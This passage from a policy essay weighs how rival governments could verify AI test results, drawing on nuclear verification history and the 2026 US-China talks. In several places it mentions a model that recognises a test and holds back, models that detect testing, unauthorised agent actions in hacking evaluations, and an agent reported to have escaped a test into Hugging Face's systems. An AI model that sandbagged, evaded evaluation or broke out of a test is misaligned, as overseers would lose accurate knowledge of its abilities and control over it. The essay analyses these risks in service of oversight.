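The multiplier is 4.3 instead of the usual 2 because three models allow only a rough estimate of how much the difference varies. American officials should therefore expect a score between 47% and 57% on their own test, and they can't be sure whether the model is above or below the threshold. Ten reference models with the same spread would cut the margin to about 2.4 points.

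Adding a constant number of percentage points also fails near the top of the scale, where a reported 96% would become 104%. Analysts can avoid this by comparing odds. In the example, the odds of solving a task are about 1.5 times as high on the American test, so 96% becomes 97% and 44% becomes 54%. The two methods give results for the new model that differ by two points, which matters when the threshold is so close.

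The correction may also fail for a new kind of model. If the reference models answer briefly and the new one reasons at length, a tight output limit in the Chinese test could cut off only the new model's answers. American analysts who applied the correction would be making the same kind of mistake as those who applied a formula from Nevada to explosions in Kazakhstan.

All of this assumes that the Chinese institute is honest. The calibration would miss several kinds of deception, and the same would be true with the countries reversed:

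- The institute tests the reference models properly but uses weak prompts on the new one. If a proper test would have given 60%, American officials should have read it as 68%, but they read 52%.
- The institute adds 8 points to each of its reference scores. The difference between the institutes seems to disappear, so the officials take the 44% at face value.
- The developer submits a weaker model than the one it uses.
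- The institute tests five new models and reports only the least dangerous.

A model that recognises the test and holds back would also escape notice, even if everyone involved were honest.

American analysts could catch inflated reference scores by running the Chinese test themselves, since they have the same three models. If the questions are secret, an enclave could sign the scores. The analysts could later check whether the model in use is the one that was tested by comparing fingerprints of the weights, provided they could see the fingerprint of the model in use. Weak prompts are harder to catch because the institute knows which models are the references, so someone would have to read the logs of the new model's test. None of these checks would reveal the four models that the institute left out.

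### Tests that can teach a rival

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union measured the same nuclear explosions. Institutes can easily test the same AI model together, as Britain, Singapore and their partners have done. But the testing methods they share may be valuable in themselves, whereas knowing a bomb's yield did not help anyone build a better one.

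*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of joint work. It judges research on verification methods and shared protocols to be less challenging for rivals than joint infrastructure or joint evaluations. One reason it gives is that testers who share their best method for bringing out a model's hacking ability, a process called elicitation, may help a rival improve its own models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A good test also gives a developer who wants a dangerous ability a way to measure progress towards it.

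They suggest that rivals hold joint evaluations on less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased content, rather than avoid them altogether. This would let Chinese and American testers learn to work together, but a calibration based on biased answers would not help anyone interpret a hacking score.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, would go further. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) counts sharing approaches to testing for dangerous capabilities among the most valuable things that talks could produce. Sheehan accepts that testing for an ability can be close to building it. A technique that makes models 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. The principle is sensible, but officials will rarely have such figures before they decide what to share.

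Cold War governments sometimes shared the parts of a sensitive technology that were safe to disclose. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. American officials could explain the early locks without revealing how the weapons worked. Under the later Open Skies Treaty, members flew unarmed observation aircraft, carrying sensors of a fixed resolution, over each other's territory. The observed country could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own.

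An AI test could also have a fixed resolution. Both institutes would examine the test program beforehand, and the program would report only how many tasks of each type the model solved. This would protect the prompts and the model's answers, but it would also hide the kind of evidence that revealed the scoring fault in Singapore's first arithmetic result.

The same problem is worse with raw data. Scientists could re-examine the June 2020 tremor near Lop Nur because the recordings were in an archive open to every signatory. AI test logs are just as easy to store and show far more about what happened, but the log of a successful cyberattack also shows readers how to repeat it.

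An institute could publish a fingerprint of the full log on the day of the test and keep the log itself secret. If a dispute arose, a few experts acceptable to both sides could read the log and confirm that nobody had altered it since. They could not tell from the fingerprint whether the log was genuine when the fingerprint was published. Several countries can record the same explosion on their own seismometers, but the log of a closed model usually comes from a single computer under the developer's control.

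### Declaring something that anyone can copy

START inspectors could check a list of missiles because each missile was in one place and had its own number. But a company can copy a model's weights to another data centre and keep the original where it was, and a fingerprint of the weights does not help inspectors find an undeclared file. The company can also train the model further after the inspectors leave.

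Proposals for AI declarations therefore often concentrate on chips, which inspectors can count. Krawec describes a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that the IAEA receives. Krawec considers this much less feasible in the short term than voluntary reporting, because it would need a central authority with the power to demand the lists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by China and the United States that would limit the scale of AI training, verified by tracking chips. Governments could enforce such a limit without believing each other's test scores, but they could not tell what a model can do from the amount of computing that went into it.

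Inspectors would also have to work much faster than nuclear inspectors do now. Baker notes that, for 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there were undeclared nuclear activities in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted its strongest inspection arrangements. Such delays may be tolerable for a uranium plant that takes years to build, but a developer might replace an AI model several times in the same period.

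Employees may be the best source for results that a company never reports. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection alongside technical methods and warns that self-reporting cannot replace external checks. Defectors helped expose Iraq's nuclear programme and the Soviet biological weapons programme. American law would do little to protect an employee in China, though, and neither government is likely to welcome leaks to the other.

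### Instruments that sign their results

Authenticated instruments could work better for AI than they did for nuclear tests. In a nuclear test, the host might interfere with what a sensor measures, but an AI model is a digital file, so an enclave can identify exactly which model it tested.

An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that China and the United States could use such methods to verify an AI treaty without revealing their secrets. The two countries would still have to agree on the test program, and the company would still choose which model to load.

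Designing the equipment together, as Britain and Norway did to verify warheads, would help both sides trust it, but would also give each a chance to hide a way to fake compliance in it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying people who find flaws.

### Companies hold the evidence

Governments owned the bombs and the test sites, so two governments could agree to exchange the data. Private companies own most of the leading AI models and hold many of the test records. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which much of the knowledge about risks is in companies and universities, while governments have the power to make policy and manage crises. To keep a promise to exchange test results, Washington or Beijing would therefore need the companies' consent or a law that compelled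 them to share the results.

Companies may refuse mutual testing even when the other party is less threatening than a rival state. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 they came close to an agreement to stress-test each other's public models but did not reach one.

Nuclear safeguards are a partial precedent because IAEA inspectors also visit commercial plants. Baker describes how countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear-armed states eased this concern by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. American AI companies might likewise object less to outside tests if their Chinese competitors had to accept the same ones.

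Companies would also worry about theft. In a 1998 report that Baker quotes, the IAEA said there had been no substantiated leak of its confidential safeguards information since 1970. The agency was describing its own record, but no government had complained of a leak either. AI weights are a more tempting target than most of what nuclear inspectors see. A thief with enough suitable chips can use a stolen model immediately, but would still have to build a reactor from stolen plans.

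### How much checking to attempt

Baker makes a detailed case for optimism about one particular kind of agreement, which would set rules for training large models on thousands of specialised chips and use mechanisms in the chips to help verify compliance. The main obstacles would be secrecy, cost and a lack of legal precedent. For each, Baker finds a nuclear agreement that overcame a similar or greater difficulty. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so disclosing the locations of data centres should be possible.

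This conclusion depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited system that they can strengthen later. Nuclear history supports starting small. The IAEA at first inspected only research reactors, then extended its inspections to other declared facilities over the 1960s. It could adopt some improvements by majority vote, but those that needed national ratification took years longer. The parties to an AI agreement would likewise need to be able to change its technical methods without a new treaty each time.

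Baker's argument is more convincing for checking how much computing a company uses than for checking what its models can do. One of Baker's examples is a rule that training must stop when a model's hacking ability reaches a set level on an objective benchmark. Chip records could help prove that the developer ran the benchmark, but the two governments would still have to agree that the benchmark measured hacking ability well.

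*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. The researchers distinguish between verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, and regard the three as complementary. For a test result, oversight might mean an auditor watching the test, proof might mean a cryptographic record of the run, and infrastructure might mean monitoring the data centre. The researchers also discuss how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. They caution that some methods are much less mature than others, and that practical arrangements will need further trials and the involvement of public authorities and companies.

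Other proposals start with an international agency. Krawec takes no side on an "IAEA for AI", but notes that critics have often dismissed the comparison as unworkable. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors also visit private chemical plants, check whether states are following agreed rules. Without an agreed limit on AI models' capabilities, such an agency would have nothing to enforce. A body modelled on the CTBTO would fit the present situation better, because it could run common tests, distribute the results and leave each government to interpret them.

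Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now and wants the United States and China to improve safety "in parallel". Officials would explain how they test models without asking each other for proof. American officials could not simply accept a Chinese assurance that a risk was being taken seriously, but detailed discussion would often show whether their counterparts had thought hard about it. Such discussion is a reasonable way to judge competence but weak evidence for a particular score, since competent testers are also better at producing a misleading one.

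Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory raise a more basic objection in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). They point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards. AI researchers have no comparable method for detecting a dangerous tendency before it causes harm, and studying the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz write about military AI, and they still want more research on arms control.

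Their objection holds for claims about how dangerous a model is, but it is too strong if applied to every test result. Another team can check a claim such as "the model solved 13 of these 41 tasks under these conditions" if it has the model, the tasks and the settings. Physical measurements also left room for argument, as the long dispute over Soviet yields showed, but both sides agreed on what a kiloton was. AI testers have no such unit for hacking ability, and changing the tasks can change how the same models rank.

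In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy rejects the idea that China and the United States must build trust before they can cooperate: "The logic is sound, but the order is wrong." Cold War governments used seismometers, satellites and inspections because they did not trust each other. Dong wants third parties to run repeatable tests, and computers to keep records that nobody can secretly alter, showing which model ran and what it did.

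Dong also distrusts American safety standards, arguing that American institutions write most of them for American products and that terms such as "frontier threshold" can be used to protect American companies and justify export controls. From Beijing's perspective, an evaluation system built around closed American models cannot be separated from those companies' interests. Dong grants that an unverified Chinese promise also does little to reassure Washington. This argument is a good reason to design the tests jointly, but it does not show that existing American measurements are wrong. Dong also accepts that models are harder to verify than missiles because they are opaque, change quickly and may detect that they are being tested.

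Xiao Qian, deputy director of the same centre, puts more weight on politics. Xiao thinks the two countries could move towards shared evaluation methods and expectations for testing before release, with a joint technical group that meets regularly. Experts need somewhere, perhaps in a third country, to compare methods and disagree openly without endangering their careers or future travel. Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting. Sheehan insists that Washington should not loosen its chip export controls in return for Chinese work on safety. The two positions are compatible only if neither government treats technical talks as a reward.

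### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI (Zhu 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). The previous official talks were two years earlier. Beijing announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

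China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the first discussions took place in September as part of trade negotiations. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reported a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

At the end of Xi's state visit to the United States later that week, both governments also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical. The White House called AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and promised the next exchange "by" November, where the Chinese text has "in". ABC News' *China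 and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

Neither announcement, as quoted, mentions exchanging test results, testing models together or giving the other side's institutes access to closed models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

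Some of those warnings could still contain test data, because AI incidents can happen during tests. Dong cites a UK AISI report of 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled hacking evaluations. Xiao mentions a reported case in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other government would learn something about what the model could do from a warning about such an event.

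*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the American think tank IAPS, would make more use of this information. It includes a joint review after an incident, with technical officials and company representatives in the working groups. The reviewers could compare what a model did with what its developer's tests had predicted. If the developer had reported that the model could not carry out such an attack, they would know that the test had missed this capability. But they would learn this only after a failure, and each government would decide which of its own incidents to report.

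IFP, another American think tank, wants Washington to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures and develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. Expectations for the first meeting were much lower. In the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the consultant Paul Triolo predicted that the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Xiao wrote in early September that Beijing had not yet set out a clear public agenda, which left Washington to shape many of the proposed topics. If the governments created the joint technical group that Xiao suggests, it could begin with reference models that both sides can already download, so no company would have to open a closed model.
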